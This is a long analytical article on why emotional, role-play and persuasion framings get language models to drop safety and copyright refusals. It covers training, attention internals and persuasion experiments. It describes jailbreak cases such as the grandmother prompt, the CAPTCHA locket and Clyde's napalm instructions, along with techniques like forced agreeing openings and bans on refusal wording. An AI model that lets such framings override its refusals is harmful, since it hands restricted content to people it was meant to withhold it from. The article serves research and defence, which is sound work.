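# Why helpfulness and safety instructions conflict inside a language model, and whether attention explains the override

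## How a language model comes to refuse, and where a conflict can arise

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on vast collections of writing, then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. The refusals are unreliable. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, users have published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developers trained or instructed it to withhold. Many jailbreaks rely on framing rather than technical tricks. They place the same request inside a story, an emotional appeal or a role for the model to play.

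The best-known framing asks the model to play a dead grandmother. In 2023, TechSpot reported that a Twitter user called Sid had used it to get Microsoft Windows product keys from ChatGPT, after direct requests by users had failed. He asked the chatbot to act as his late grandmother, who would read him Windows keys to help him fall asleep, and it gave him a handful. The keys were generic, probably from the web, and reportedly could install Windows but not activate it. The exchange still counts as a successful jailbreak by the definition in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early systematic study of the subject, which requires only that the model give an on-topic response, accurate or not, to a request that its training should have made it refuse. The same framing also got Clyde, a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, to give instructions for making napalm, according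 to the OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023).

Dark Reading's *Bing Chat LLM Tricked Into Circumventing CAPTCHA Filter* (2023) describes a better-documented exchange that includes both the refusal and the reversal. Denis Shiryaev showed Microsoft's Bing Chat a CAPTCHA, a distorted string of letters that websites use to tell people from programs, and asked it to read the letters. Bing Chat refused, replying that the image was a CAPTCHA. Shiryaev then pasted the same image onto a photograph of a locket and said that his grandmother had died and that the letters were a private code between them. Bing Chat expressed sympathy and read the letters correctly. Because he had changed both the picture and the words, the exchange doesn't show that the story caused the reversal. It does suggest that the model could have read the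 letters the first time.

Windows Central's *ChatGPT falls for a "dead grandma" scam* describes the trick working again on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, although users said the keys were useless and the screenshot shows no earlier refusal for comparison. According to Dnevnik.hr's *Napad koji ne izgleda kao napad*, a Croatian news report, companies quickly fixed the most obvious weaknesses, and people who probe chatbots have since moved towards gradual persuasion.

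Shiryaev wanted the same letters both times, presumably from the same model, but the answer changed. One explanation is that training gave the model two aims, to be helpful and to be safe, and that a sad story makes helpfulness outweigh safety. A popular version adds that the model pays more attention to the story than to the rule. Both sound reasonable, but they use everyday words ("aims", "attention", "rule") whose technical counterparts behave rather differently, so the mechanism needs explaining before either can be judged.

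### What training leaves in the weights

The first stage, pretraining, has a single task: predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position in a text the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to reduce

loss = −log p(actual next token, given all the tokens before it)

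averaged over an enormous amount of text. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Nearly all of the model's knowledge enters here, including knowledge that nobody meant to hand out. The experiments in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered almost the entire text of two in-copyright books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a model that declines to print a protected passage may well be able to print it.

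A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write ten more questions. Developers therefore train it to follow instructions, usually by several methods in turn. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model requests with good responses and apply the pretraining loss to the responses. In preference tuning, they show it two responses to the same request and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an unusually open model, describes the methods in this order.

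Developers train current models for language modelling, instruction following and safety, as Wei and colleagues say, but a good part of the refusal training is mixed in with the other training rather than given its own later stage. The Olmo 3 recipe, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces it, has 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The fine-tuning examples include 302,406 ordinary conversations from a collection called WildChat, 136,833 exercises in following precise instructions and, under the heading of safety, 10,957 examples from CoCoNot, a set built around requests that a model should decline. The fine-tuning loss is the same for all of them. Helpfulness and safety examples therefore adjust the same weights, and the model has no separate module for either.

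The Olmo developers released copies of the model from each stage of training, so outsiders can see at which stage refusals appear. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter versions unsafe requests from a test set called SORRY-Bench and measured how often they gave substantive help. The base model did so 39.0% of the time, and the rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning raised the rate again, and after reinforcement learning it was 3.9%. On a second test set, AILuminate, the figures were 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% for the fine-tuned model and 9.8% for the final model.

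The other 61% of the base model's answers are not all refusals, because an answer that wanders off the subject also counts as safe. Latif and colleagues also took one response per request and used another language model as the judge, which makes a gap of 0.9 points close to meaningless, though the 5-point gap on AILuminate is harder to dismiss. Greater helpfulness may not explain the rise after fine-tuning, since the stages differ in their data as well as their methods. Training a model to follow instructions also does not necessarily make it refuse less. Among the experimental versions of Olmo that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, the one trained on instruction following gave unsafe help only 10.3% of the time on SORRY-Bench, while the one trained on general tasks gave it 55.7% of the time, well above the base model.

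### What the model receives

A language model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens. OpenAI's guide to the "harmony" format of its open-weight gpt-oss models describes how software assembles that sequence. Each message has a role and sits between special markers. The first is a short technical message with the date and a few settings. The second is the developer's message, which is what most people mean by the system prompt, and the third is the user's message. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

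These last template tokens are the answer-start position. The model has processed the whole prompt and written nothing, so anything that tips the first words towards a refusal or towards compliance has to have reached this point. (The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before the final answer. For them the position marks the start of the reasoning, and the reasoning itself can still change the outcome.)

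OpenAI also ranks the roles by priority in case of conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. This kind of ranking is called an instruction hierarchy. The role labels in the format do not enforce it. A developer's rule and a user's story both reach the model as tokens, so the model must have learned that the rule outranks the story.

Two refusals can look alike from outside but have different sources. In one, a developer's system prompt forbids reproducing song lyrics, and the assistant turns down a user who asks for the words of a song. That rule is a written instruction at definite positions in the prompt, so the model can attend to it. In the other, the system prompt is empty and the model declines to explain how to make napalm. The prompt contains no rule against this, so the safety refusal comes from the weights, and only the words of the request trigger it.

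The difference matters for the popular explanation because a model could literally give more attention to a grandmother than to a ban on lyrics, but the napalm prompt contains no rule to attend to. For the napalm refusal, a supporter of the attention explanation has to say instead that the story draws attention away from the words in the request that would have triggered the refusal. Public cases often leave it unclear which sort of refusal was at work. Microsoft may have trained Bing Chat to refuse to solve CAPTCHAs, put a line about them in its system prompt, or done both, and Shiryaev's exchange would look the same.

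### Inside a layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers: stacks of layers, often several dozen. Each token has a running vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and every layer adds to that list. The running vector is the token's residual stream. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, write the step from one layer to the next in this form, some rescaling aside:

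new state = old state + feed-forward output + attention output

The feed-forward part computes what it adds to each token's vector from that vector alone. Only attention brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

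Attention therefore plays a part in every safety refusal and every failure to refuse, because the word "napalm" can influence the answer-start position only through attention. A serious explanation has to identify what attention did differently, since its involvement alone doesn't explain either outcome.

Each attention layer has several heads working side by side. For the token it is updating, a head computes a query vector q. For that token and each earlier one it computes a key vector kᵢ and a transformed version of the token's content, vᵢ. All of these come from multiplying the tokens' states by matrices that the model learned in training. Then:

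score: sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

attention weight: aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

attention output: a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The middle line is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1, so raising one token's weight lowers the total weight on the others by the same amount.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens: "grandmother", "keys" and an answer-start token, which the head is updating. Let d be 4, so √d is 2. Each content vector has two numbers, the first of which pushes the reply towards refusal. All the values are invented.

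| Token | q · k | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Transformed content | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grandmother | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0.2, 0) | (0.133, 0) |
| keys | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (3, 0) | (0.735, 0) |
| answer-start | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.090) |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, (0.868, 0.090). "Grandmother" receives two thirds of the attention, but "keys", with a quarter of it, contributes about 85% of the output in the refusal direction because its transformed content is much larger in that direction. Anyone who looked only at the weights would get the head's effect backwards. This is a good reason to distinguish attention weight from attention output, and part of why researchers disagree about how much attention weights explain.

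### Three places where a conflict can lie

People who say that helpfulness and safety conflict inside a model may have quite different things in mind.

People who say that helpfulness and safety conflict may mean that they conflict during training. Two training examples can push the weights in opposite directions: a conversation in which the assistant plays a character well teaches the model to go along with what the user sets up, while an example of a refusal teaches it to stop. For most requests, such as a question about cake, the helpful answer is also the safe one. Wei and colleagues argue that some jailbreaks exploit requests for which the two objectives favor different responses, a hypothesis they call competing objectives. But training has finished by the time a user types anything, and the user is dealing with a fixed set of weights and whatever tendencies they encode.

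Or they may mean a conflict within the prompt, as when the system prompt forbids lyrics and the user asks for them. Anyone can find this conflict by reading the text, without access to the model. A grandmother story sent with an empty system prompt contains no such conflict, because a bereavement does not contradict a request for product keys.

A conflict can also arise as the reply takes shape. At the answer-start position, one attention head may add something that favours an apology while another adds something that favours "Of course". Because the residual stream is a sum, the two can cancel each other. If only two openings are in the running and the refusal scores one point higher than the compliant answer, the softmax gives the refusal a probability of 73%. A framing that shifts the difference by two points towards compliance lowers this to 27%. This can happen without anything deleting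 the refusal signal, as long as the contributions favouring compliance outweigh it.

Evidence for a conflict in one of these places is not necessarily evidence for a conflict in another. Developers may well have trained helpfulness against safety, yet a particular story may leave no internal trace of danger in the model, so that there is no safety signal for helpfulness to override in that reply. Training history alone also does not determine what a model will do. Latif and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and then on. The share of unsafe answers was higher with reasoning on at every size, rising from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters, for instance, and paired tests detected a significant difference at the three smaller sizes. Each model had the same weights, and therefore the same training history, in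 both runs, so the difference has to come from what happened between the prompt and the answer.

### Reading an internal state and changing it

A model's internal signals aren't visible in the chat window, but researchers who have its weights can record its internal states. They often interpret these recordings with a probe, which is a simple classifier. For example, they might run the model on a few hundred harmful and a few hundred harmless requests, save the vector at the position where each answer starts, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new requests, the vector contains information that separates the groups. This doesn't show that the model uses that information. A probe might also be able to identify the prompt's language from the same vector, but that would not mean the language caused the refusal.

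To test whether something causes a model's answer, researchers have to intervene by changing it and checking whether the answer changes too. Ben-Tov and colleagues use two kinds of intervention to study optimised suffixes, the machine-searched and usually unreadable strings that some attackers add to a request. The first, a knockout, tests whether a route through the model is necessary for the attack. They set the attention scores between chosen tokens to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero, and count how many successful jailbreaks now fail. The second, patching, tests whether what travels along the route is enough for the attack to succeed. They copy the attention output at the answer-start position from a successful attack into a run where the attack had failed, and check whether it now succeeds.

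In the three-token example, a knockout that cuts off "grandmother" raises the weight on "keys" from 0.245 to 0.731 and the push towards refusal from 0.868 to about 2.19. The story in this invented head was therefore weakening the refusal by taking attention away from "keys", even though "keys" supplied most of the push all along. The table of weights and outputs could not show this because it described only one run. However, cutting a route or splicing in a foreign vector can put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce, and the answer may then change only because the intervention broke something. A knockout that turns compliance into refusal is therefore more convincing when the altered model still answers harmless questions normally.

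## What emotional and role-play framing does to safety and copyright restrictions

Anecdotes such as Shiryaev's locket are weak evidence that a story can make a model drop a restriction, and looking inside the model for a cause only makes sense if the effect is real. Refusals still fail. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots despite their safety refusals. But showing that a story made the difference requires sending the same request many times with the story and many times without it, because chatbot replies are partly random and a model may refuse a request once and grant it a minute later.

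### Four kinds of framing

Researchers classify even the grandmother prompt differently. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, treat it as an emotional appeal, one of 40 persuasion techniques they collected from the social sciences. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort jailbreaks into seven families, with role-play and fiction in one and emotional appeals in another. The grandmother prompt fits both of these families because it mentions a bereavement and gives the model a part to play. If it works, either element could be responsible, or it might need both.

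Mixtures like this seem common. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students each spend two hours attacking an Italian language model. They designed their labels to record several techniques in one conversation because attackers often combine them.

It helps to distinguish four framings. An emotional appeal expresses grief, fear or distress. A claim of authority is about who is asking or who has approved the request. A moral justification gives a good purpose for the answer, such as research or preventing harm. A fictional role presents the reply as a character's words.

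Framings differ in whether they can justify a different response. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose may be entitled to an answer that a stranger is not, and a true statement of purpose can make a request acceptable, although the model usually can't verify the user's job or purpose. Grief doesn't make a napalm recipe any safer to hand out, and neither does having a character recite it.

The evidence is also uneven. Controlled experiments have tested authority, expressed emotion and, since 2026, fictional roles, but moral justification is harder to find on its own. In one successful prompt that Zeng and colleagues published, the user appeals to public safety but also claims to be a forensic expert, so it is unclear which made the difference.

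### Changing one cue at a time

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiment on social cues, in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They held 126,000 conversations with three models that reason before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each one, they asked for help making one of six regulated substances, including a steroid, an opioid and a stimulant. They tested seven principles of persuasion from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context without the persuasive element. They ran each of the 252 combinations of model, substance, principle and prompt version 500 times.

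The researchers tested every candidate substance from the US drug schedules and a federal list of regulated chemicals, then picked one per category from those that the models neither always refused nor always explained. An effect can show up in either direction with these borderline requests, but the results may not carry over to requests that a model always refuses.

Another language model graded each reply as a refusal, a partial answer that named chemicals but withheld details such as quantities, or a full procedure. The compliance rates count both partial and full answers, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026). Human raters rated a random sample of 70 conversations, and their ratings correlated with the model's at about 0.73.

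| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Control | Persuasive | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model had already granted an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | The person asking was family | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Other people commonly ask the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A famous expert was asking | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Time was running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
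| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user had gone to some trouble first | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment accounts for about a third of that increase, and the average increase for the other six principles is roughly 12 percentage points. These figures pool the three models, but Meincke and colleagues report that compliance rose for every principle in every model, and that 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

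Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with the steroid request 6% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an unknown woman and 66% when it attributed it to a sister. This 60-point increase is far larger than the pooled 22-point increase for unity, so compliance must have risen much less for other combinations of model and substance.

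The sister prompt is about as close as this experiment comes to the grandmother prompt, because it puts a family member in a short fictional scene. But the control prompt used the same scene with a stranger, so comparing the two doesn't measure any effect of the role-play. Nobody in the scene was grieving, either.

Control rates range from 19% to 57% even though every row uses the same models and substances, so the supposedly neutral text around the request evidently had a large effect. In the published example for commitment, the control is just the question. Its 47% rate was higher than the rates for four of the seven persuasive prompts. The sister prompt did better than the stranger prompt, but no better than the plain question.

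This comparison across rows is rough because each principle had its own wording, and Meincke and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the principles. Still, it limits what one can conclude about framing. A social cue changes the answer when the rest of the prompt stays the same, but it doesn't follow that putting a request in a story makes a model comply more often than asking plainly does.

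One possible reason the elaborate prompts did so poorly is that they look like manipulation. The models' written reasoning sometimes named the tactic, and Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model detects one. They had to make the time pressure less conspicuous before it worked on newer models. The study's prompts were therefore fairly subtle, and an obvious, tearful plea might do worse. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that a survey of people saying the model should comply makes compliance more likely, while a survey of AIs has no effect. They gave no figures, but if this holds up, the content of the cue matters, not just the presence of extra text.

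An earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect. Across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%. Better safety training may explain some of the fall from 39 points to 16, but the requests changed along with the models. The older study included requests for a harmless insult as well as for restricted chemicals.

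### A human tactic that often backfires

Meincke and colleagues call this behaviour "parahuman" because the models respond to social pressure much as people do. If this is a general rule, other tactics that work on people should also work on models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested one such tactic, in which someone makes a large request that the other person refuses, then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. In the original field experiment on people (Cialdini et al., 1975), this raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%.

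Jordan used 60 questions, each asking for a negative opinion about one member of a class of real institutions. A larger version of each question demanded a ranking of every member, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult for anyone who disagreed. Jordan gave nine production models each original question both on its own and immediately after its larger version. Two other models judged every reply, and a reply counted as compliant only if both judged it compliant.

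Claude Opus 5 answered the small question 29.3% of the time on its own and 65.8% of the time after the large one. Three other Anthropic models also became more compliant, by 14 to 26 points. Compliance fell by 15.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 23.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 is one of the three models that Meincke and colleagues had tested, and none of the three responded the way people do. The changes in the other two, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

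The two studies don't contradict each other, because these were opinion questions rather than dangerous ones, and Jordan tested a different tactic. But they make it hard to believe that models share a general, human-like susceptibility. If a certain kind of story works on one model, a developer can't assume it will work on the next, even when both come from the same company.

In one of Jordan's control conditions, a neutral factual question before the request lowered compliance on all nine models, by about 18 points on average. This also helps explain the commitment result in the drug study, where the persuasive version had an extra exchange before the request and the published control did not. It seems more likely that commitment worked because the model had just granted a request of the same kind than because there had been an earlier exchange.

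### When the request changes along with the framing

The best-known figures on persuasion are older and call for more caution. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using one persuasion technique at a time. They first tested the rewritten requests on GPT-3.5 itself, which had refused all 42 plain versions. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective, succeeding more than 60% of the time in some categories of harm, while threats did poorly. Negative emotional appeals worked better for political campaigning than for unlicensed legal advice, which again suggests that a technique's effectiveness depends on the request.

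In a second experiment, the researchers tried all 40 techniques on each of 50 harmful requests, for up to ten rounds. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each eventually gave harmful answers to at least 92% of the requests. Claude 1 and Claude 2 gave none in three rounds, so differences between developers were already large.

The 92% is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in as many as 400 attempts. If attempts were independent and each had the same probability p of success, then

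probability of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and with n = 400, a success rate of just 0.63% per attempt would be enough to reach 92%. The real rate was probably higher, since GPT-4 gave way on 88% of the requests within three rounds. But the headline figure doesn't mean that a persuasive prompt works nine times out of ten. It measures what a persistent attacker can achieve, which is a reasonable thing for a developer to worry about and a poor guide to the effect of any one story.

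Another problem is that the fine-tuned model rewrote the whole message, whereas framing in the strict sense leaves the request unchanged. In one printed example, a plea about the suffering that explosives cause ends by asking for a high-level account of the chemistry, which is a different request from asking for a recipe.

Jordan tested such a change on 265 requests for usable material that models had refused, rewriting each to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models no longer refused 263 of them. The change in request can't account for all of Zeng and colleagues' results, because they counted a success only when a judge model gave the answer the highest possible score for harmfulness. But it could account for some of them, so we can't tell from their figures how much the emotion or the authority contributed by itself.

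### Emotion without the role-play

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) separate emotion from role-play in *EmoRSS*. They took 512 requests, some benign and some harmful, from standard test sets. They then made a second copy of each, adding a first-person statement of feeling before the unchanged request, with no character to play. The statements came from six families of emotional expression with eight templates each. Human annotators and GPT-4o reviewed a sample to check that the additions hadn't changed the request's aim or risk.

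The researchers ran both copies on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. As well as grading the full replies, they measured the models' leaning at the answer-start position. They drew up one list of tokens that typically open a refusal and an equally long list of tokens that typically open a compliant answer, and computed

M = log(sum of exp(score) over refusal tokens) − log(sum of exp(score) over compliance tokens)

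This is the logarithm of the odds that the first token comes from the refusal list, if it comes from either list.

On benign requests, emotion pushed both models towards refusal. For Llama, M rose by 0.73 on average, which roughly doubles those odds (e^0.73 ≈ 2.1), and it refused 21.4% of benign requests, up from 17.2%. In the paper's example, a distressed user gets reassurance but no answer. Harmful requests showed no consistent shift, and Llama complied with none of them, with or without the emotion.

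This is decent evidence that distress doesn't weaken refusals by itself, but it has some gaps. Llama's compliance with harmful requests started at zero, so the requests may have been too clear-cut for a small effect to show. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by picking borderline substances. Stating a feeling is also different from offering it as a reason to grant the request, as the grandmother prompt did with grief. And Miao and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kuznetsov and colleagues in which stress-inducing text increased compliance with harmful requests. I wouldn't expect the effect to go in the same direction for every emotion and every model.

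Results from the insult prompts in the earlier study by Meincke and colleagues point weakly in the same direction. GPT-4o mini agreed to insult the user 19% of the time when the prompt contained only the request. The rate was 2% when the user first confided that few people understood how they felt, and 47% when the user also described the model as being like family. This is a special case, because a user's unhappiness is a good reason not to insult them. But someone who tested only the last version might well have attributed the increase to the emotion, when it came from the family tie.

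Experiments on emotional prompts can easily confuse the effect of emotion with the effect of other changes in wording. *Under Pressure* (2026) gave small language models a coding task with a constraint they could not honestly meet, then varied the emotional tone of a follow-up message. But the message meant to convey pressure also told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, while the calm one asked for the most truthful answer. If the models cheated more under pressure, the permission could be the cause as easily as the emotion. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) isolates emotion better by putting one emotional sentence before an otherwise identical question, but it tests ordinary tasks such as maths problems, not refusals.

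To find out what the sadness in a sad role-play contributes, an experimenter would need four versions of each request: plain, with the emotion only, with the role only, and with both. The quantity of interest is then

(both − role only) − (emotion only − plain)

where each term is a compliance rate. A result near zero would mean that the emotion adds the same amount whether or not there is a character to play. A large positive result would mean that the emotion works mainly inside the fiction. None of the persuasion experiments above ran all four versions, so they leave open whether the grandmother's death matters at all once the model has agreed to play her.

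### What a copyright refusal requires

None of these experiments were designed to test requests for copyrighted text, so they don't show whether an emotional story makes a model more likely to reproduce a song or a chapter of a novel. The results on drug synthesis may not apply to copyright either, because whether a copyright refusal protects anything depends on three conditions.

To reproduce a copyrighted text, the model must first have memorised it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had with the two novel-length works in *Extracting books from production language models*. Models don't memorise everything they have seen, and if a user asks for the words of an obscure song, the model may make some up. Under the definition in *Jailbroken*, that would still be a successful jailbreak, because the model has broken its rule against supplying lyrics. This definition is too broad for copyright, since the model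 hasn't reproduced the song.

Next, the model must recognise the text as protected, which is easier when the user gives a title or an author's name than when they describe the text vaguely. A model may refuse to recite a poem that is long out of copyright, or print a modern one that it treats as traditional. In the second case there is no refusal for a story to override, so a user who gets the poem hasn't jailbroken the model.

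Finally, the model itself must apply the rule, whether trained or written. A product can also have a separate filter that blocks text after the model produces it. In the chat window, such a block can look much like a refusal, but an emotional appeal to the model would not affect the filter. Jordan therefore logged blocks by the providers' filters separately, and an experiment on copyright would have to do the same.

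Dangerous information differs from copyrighted lyrics. A person can misuse a napalm recipe whatever reason they gave for wanting it, and a paraphrase works as well as the original. Lyrics are usually easy to find online, the harm from printing them once is mostly commercial, and a summary is normally fine. Whether lyrics can be reproduced also depends on the circumstances. US fair-use law, for example, weighs the purpose of the use, the amount taken, the nature of the work, and the effect on its market. A model can reasonably give a critic two lines for a review, but a user who wants the entire song has a weaker case.

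Framing is harder to define for copyright because the purpose of a request helps decide whether it is acceptable. A request for napalm instructions can be considered the same request after the user adds a purpose. But if a user asks for song lyrics and mentions a review, a model that changes its answer may be applying the rule correctly. Bereavement is a cleaner test because it gives the user a sympathetic reason to want the whole song, but has little to do with criticism and doesn't change the amount requested.

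Copyright refusals may be easier to talk a model out of than safety refusals, since the stakes are lower and the boundary is blurry, but this is a guess. The drug study offers some indirect support, because its effects appeared on requests where refusals were already inconsistent. However, a developer facing lawsuits from publishers may have trained against verbatim copying much harder than the harm alone would justify.

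Even a good measurement of copying would leave the mechanism open. Let m be the share of requested texts that the model has memorised, r the share of those that it recognises as protected, and a the share of the recognised ones to which it applies the rule. If it prints every memorised text that it doesn't refuse, and there is no filter, then

share of texts printed = m × (1 − r × a)

Suppose m is 0.8 and both r and a are 0.9. The model then prints about 15% of the texts. If a sad story lowers recognition (r) from 0.9 to 0.5, the figure rises to 44%. It rises to the same level if the story instead lowers application of the rule (a) from 0.9 to 0.5. In the first case the model more often fails to recognize that a text is protected, while in the second it more often prints a text it has recognized as protected.

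An experimenter could rule out some possibilities using only the model's output. They could ask for memorised texts, some in copyright and some not, both plainly and inside the same sad story, and compare the output with the originals word for word. If the story increased the copying of both kinds, it might simply be helping the model to recall the words. If it increased only the copying of protected texts, it would have weakened the refusal. The experimenter would still need to look at the model's internal states, or at least ask it separately whether a text is protected, to tell whether it failed to recognise the protection or failed to apply the rule.

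## The objective-conflict account: helpfulness and continuation against safety

Some models fail to recognise that a request is off limits, while others recognise it and answer anyway. The best-known explanation for the second failure is competing objectives. Most prompts let a model continue text fluently, follow instructions and stay safe at once. But Wei and colleagues argue that a user can write a prompt to which any safe reply would either be unlikely text or disobey an instruction, so the model has to do badly on at least one objective.

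Following instructions is a form of helpfulness, but continuing a text fluently isn't, since a base model does it without any training in helpfulness. This account therefore differs from the popular version, in which helpfulness simply overrides safety.

### Forcing the choice

The clearest demonstration by Wei and colleagues is a prompt that tells the model to open with a cheerful phrase of agreement and then answer a harmful request. They explain its success in two steps. First, the model writes the phrase because an instruction about how to begin is harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Second, once the reply has opened this way, a refusal is improbable because refusals rarely follow enthusiastic agreement in the text the model learned from.

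Another of their prompts targets the wording of refusals with a list of style rules, including bans on apologies, disclaimers and several words common in refusals. A model that follows these rules gives less probability to the tokens that start a refusal, so it is more likely to start with an answer. Once it has started, fluent continuation favours finishing the answer.

To check that these details mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeing phrase with a plain greeting and inverted the rules so that the model should, for instance, consider apologising. They tried each version on 32 requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and labelled the replies by hand. The table shows how often each model gave an on-topic answer.

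| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| With an agreeing opening | 22% | 0% |
| With a neutral greeting instead | 6% | 0% |
| With rules against refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| With those rules inverted | 0% | 0% |

These success rates are history. Both models date from the spring of 2023, and the numbers are no guide to how current models behave.

The comparisons are still useful. The agreeing phrase and the greeting both require the model to obey a harmless instruction about its first words, so the difference between their results isolates the continuation step. On GPT-4 that difference is suggestive but small, at seven successes out of 32 requests against two. The inverted rules are a less clean control because they encourage the model to apologise. But GPT-4 answered only one of the 32 requests with the inverted rules, the same number as with no added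 rules, so the original rules must have raised compliance, and adding a list of rules evidently wasn't enough to do so.

The agreeing opening never worked on Claude v1.3, and neither did any of the study's role-play prompts. These included a popular one that succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4 and 97% on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. The training seems to have been rather broad, since Claude also refused a harmless control request made inside one of these roles.

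They explain role-play jailbreaks in the same way as the other two prompts. Detailed directions for playing a character engage instruction following, and a reply that has to open with the character's name engages continuation. They didn't test the grandmother prompt, but it would fit this pattern, because a sudden refusal is an odd next sentence once a reply has begun as a tender bedtime speech. This explanation doesn't depend on the user's grief, so a cheerful version of the prompt should work just as well.

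### The trade-off in training

Researchers at Anthropic measured a conflict between helpfulness and safety before ChatGPT existed. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), they paid workers to talk with a model and compare two possible replies at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the worse one.

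From these choices they trained preference models, which give a reply a score. The difference between two scores corresponds to the probability that a person would prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The scores then served as the reward when they trained the assistant itself by reinforcement learning.

A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. If the two qualities were unrelated, each model should have scored about 50% on the other's test. Instead, each systematically picked the wrong reply. The more helpful reply to a harmful request tends to be the more harmful one, so a model trained only on helpfulness will prefer it. For a request about how to become a serial killer, *Safe RLHF* (2023) ranks the reply that complies higher for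 helpfulness and the refusal higher for harmlessness.

Preference models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned to judge both, and the large models lost little accuracy in doing so. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones and judging each by the appropriate standard.

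This is in some tension with Wei and colleagues' view that scale won't resolve competing objectives. A large enough model may face little trade-off on requests it can classify correctly. But the preference models judged only finished replies to prompts like those in their training data, and nobody was trying to make them choose between the objectives. Scale could reduce the conflict on ordinary requests without preventing a prompt from recreating it.

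Wei and colleagues have a specific reason for their view. The training objective of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based, includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, so safety training always trades off against pretraining. Bai and colleagues used a similar penalty:

total reward = preference score − 0.001 × divergence from the starting model

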